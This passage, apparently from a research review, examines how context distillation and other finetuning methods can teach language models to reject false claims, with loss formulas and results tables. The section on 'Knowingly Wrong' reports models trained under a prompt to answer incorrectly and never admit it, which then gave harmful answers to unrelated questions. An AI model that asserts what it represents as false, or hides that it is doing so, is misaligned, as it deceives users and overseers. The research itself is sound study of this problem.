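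The model may not need to judge whether a notice is true. The notices came from fictional organisations, so it had no facts to check them against. More than three-quarters of the false ones came from two groups of topics, consumer finance and technology, and disaster and health scams. In the university example, the false notice sets an urgent deadline and threatens a loss of money, while the genuine one does neither. A model could learn to refuse messages with that tone, which would help with real scams but would also make it refuse a real university's notice of a real deadline. Testing the model on urgent but genuine notices would show how much of the improvement depends on tone.

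The method can still be useful, because tone is a fair clue to a scam. But the result is weak evidence about false claims in general, many of which appear in calm, well-written text. The researchers also used the same four tools in training and testing and did not measure the models' general abilities.

### Matching a model that has read the document

In context distillation, the trained replies come from a model that has a document in front of it. It starts with two copies of the same model, called the teacher and the student. The teacher reads a document d and answers a question q about it. The student sees only the question, and training adjusts it to give the answer the teacher gave. The loss is a sum over the positions in the answer:

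L = Σ KL( P_T(· | d, q, h) ‖ P_S(· | q, h) ).

Here h is the part of the answer already written, and P_T and P_S are the probabilities the teacher and student give each possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. It is the sum of P_T log(P_T / P_S) over all possible next tokens, and it is 0 when the two sets match.

Each training step pushes each of the student's logits by the teacher's probability minus the student's. The table applies this to the four answers from the first section in two cases, using made-up probabilities for the teacher. In the first case, the teacher has read that A is a myth and B is the truth. In the second, it has read only that A is a myth.

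| Answer | Student before | Teacher, told the truth | Push | Teacher, told only that A is false | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the false claim | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| B, the truth | 0.50 | 0.95 | +0.45 | 0.61 | +0.11 |
| C, another falsehood | 0.25 | 0.02 | −0.23 | 0.31 | +0.06 |
| D, a remaining answer | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.06 | +0.01 |

Next-token training on A raised its logit by 0.80, but the training here lowers it, even though the document states the claim. If the document also gives the truth, the logit of B rises strongly and that of C, the other falsehood, falls. After a bare denial, C rises along with B, much as it does under the unlikelihood loss, because the teacher has no information about which of the remaining answers is right.

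### Passing on a denial

Context distillation seems to have two advantages over training on the warning itself. The student is never given the document, so it isn't trained to reproduce the document's wording of the claim. It is also trained on the plain question, so the change in its answers doesn't have to generalize from prompts that contain a warning.

The method also uses a model's ability to recognise documents with disclaimers as false when they are in its prompt. Slocum and colleagues' model had this ability, but next-token training seems to leave it unused. A teacher with such a document in its context could answer questions about Roman concrete correctly, or at least cast doubt on the false story, and the student would learn from those answers.

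If the teacher overlooks the denial, the student learns the false claim, and Yoon, Lim and colleagues found that current models often repeat an answer that the question has just ruled out. The teacher can also begin its answer by restating the false claim, which trains the student to restate it too. Questions can cause the same problem. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this method, and the loss in its formula covers the questions as well as the answers, so a question that repeated the false claim would become a training target.

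### What researchers have measured

Eyuboglu's team wanted a model to answer questions about a long text without rereading it each time. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a small stored prefix, a set of internal values that stands in for the text. After next-token training on the raw text, the model could reproduce it almost perfectly but did poorly on other kinds of questions. The team then had the model write conversations about the text and trained the prefix on those. Distillation on these conversations scored 33.5 on a test of translation from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, compared with 24.9 for next-token training on the same conversations. Distillation also led by 3.7 percentage points on LongHealth, a set of questions about fictional patient records.

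Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Where Should a Document Live*. They trained the model itself, using a LoRA adapter on Qwen3-8B for each document. Distillation averaged 64.6 across five sets of questions, and next-token training averaged 60.9.

| Questions about | Distillation | Next-token training |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 75.2 | 72.6 |
| Stories and articles | 73.7 | 70.7 |
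| Research papers | 50.3 | 46.9 |
| Company accounts | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Technical support | 74.8 | 73.2 |

Both methods in this table trained on the teacher's answers rather than the raw document, so distillation's lead of nearly four points measures the benefit of matching all of the teacher's probabilities instead of only the tokens it wrote. This could matter for doubtful claims. The teacher here always wrote its most likely token, so next-token training would treat an answer the teacher gave a probability of 0.6 as if it were certain, while distillation would preserve the teacher's uncertainty. Neither method matched a model with the document in its prompt, which averaged 73.6.

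*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) compares distillation with next-token training on raw documents. One of its two collections has 5,000 invented news stories that contradict what models have already learned, and the questions test whether a model favours the new fact over the outdated one. For each method, the team chose settings that limited the damage to instruction following, maths and coding. Ordinary context distillation, in which the teacher model generates continuations of the documents, beat next-token training in only four of eight comparisons. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it scored 32.1% on the news questions, compared with 36.3% for next-token training.

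Their own variant did better, reaching 44.2% on the same questions, but it would be a poor choice for denied claims. It splits a document before one of its sentences and gives the earlier text to the teacher but not the student. It then trains the student to match the teacher's predictions for that sentence. If the earlier text is a warning and the sentence is the false claim, the student learns to predict the claim without the warning.

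A teacher can also learn to give more useful answers. In *RoDeL*, Yan, Mao and colleagues (2026) rewarded a teacher for how well a student answered questions after learning from it, and trained the student to make better use of what it had learned. Training both roles together raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average scores by 20.8 points on the kinds of question used in training and 17.7 points on other kinds. A trainer could try rewarding a teacher when its answers lead the student to reject a false claim.

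These results on recall and comprehension show that a student can learn what a document says, which is different from learning that something the document mentions is false. LongHealth includes questions about negation, such as what a patient does not have, but Rakotonirina and colleagues don't report a separate score for them. The case for using distillation to teach disbelief therefore rests on how the method works, not on these scores.

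### Replies that part from belief

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, studied what happens when a model learns to state things that it still represents as false. They finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about maths, trivia, cooking and sport, using five levels of wrongness and training on each level separately. They then asked the model unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers, such as harmful or malicious ones. With maths training data, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on mildly wrong answers to over 60% after training on the most wrong, although none of the training data was harmful and the model's general abilities hardly changed.

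They next taught the model 12 false claims, one at a time, each contradicting a fact it already held firmly. One claim was that Remain had won the Brexit referendum. The model wrote the training answers itself, under a system prompt that told it to answer questions on the subject incorrectly and never admit it. The team then trained the model on the questions and answers without that prompt. This is close to context distillation, with an instruction to mislead in place of the document.

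After training, every model asserted its false fact. The team used a truth probe to measure how much of the original belief survived. They subtracted the probe's average score for the false statements from its average score for the true ones, then divided by the spread of its scores on unrelated prompts. A higher result, meaning that more of the original belief survived, correlated with greater misalignment, at 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The 0.96 probably leaves out Pluto, an outlier, because the paper later gives the same figure with Pluto excluded.

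How the answers presented the falsehood also mattered. In a second version, the system prompt described a world in which the false fact was true and told the model that it knew this. The resulting answers covered the same types of question at similar length, but models trained on them generally believed the false fact more and were less misaligned. This held for all 12 facts on the first set of questions and for 11 on the second. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any dataset, so screening for harmful content would not have revealed the difference.

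### From asserting falsehoods to rejecting them

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the conflict between what a model says and what it believes causes the misalignment. Their evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a correlation across a dozen facts, and the two versions differed in wording as well as in how much belief survived. The probe results from the two experiments also seem to conflict. In the first, the probe separated wrong answers from the truth less clearly as the answers became more wrong and the models more misaligned, though the models' multiple-choice answers still favoured the truth. In the second, the probe still separated true from false most clearly in the most misaligned models.

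The study trained models to assert falsehoods and did not test training them to reject falsehoods. Training a model to say that cakes don't bake best at 450°F creates no conflict if the model already represents that as true. But if a model has absorbed a retracted finding from hundreds of papers that cite it, training it to reply "That finding is false" teaches it to say something it represents as untrue. According to the paper, a correction that contradicts what the model has learned looks the same to it as a false fact. It is unknown whether training on such corrections would also cause misalignment. The study did not test the full distillation loss or facts from after the model's training data ended.

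The results are still a reason to write the trained replies carefully. A bare rejection, like the fixed sentence in *Beyond Belief*, gives the model no basis for changing what it believes. A reply that explains why the journal retracted the paper and what later studies found gives it a consistent account to learn, as the second version of the false facts did. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues recommend checking what an updated model believes as well as what it says. For a rejected claim, that would mean giving the model a task where the claim matters and seeing whether it uses the claim or the correction.
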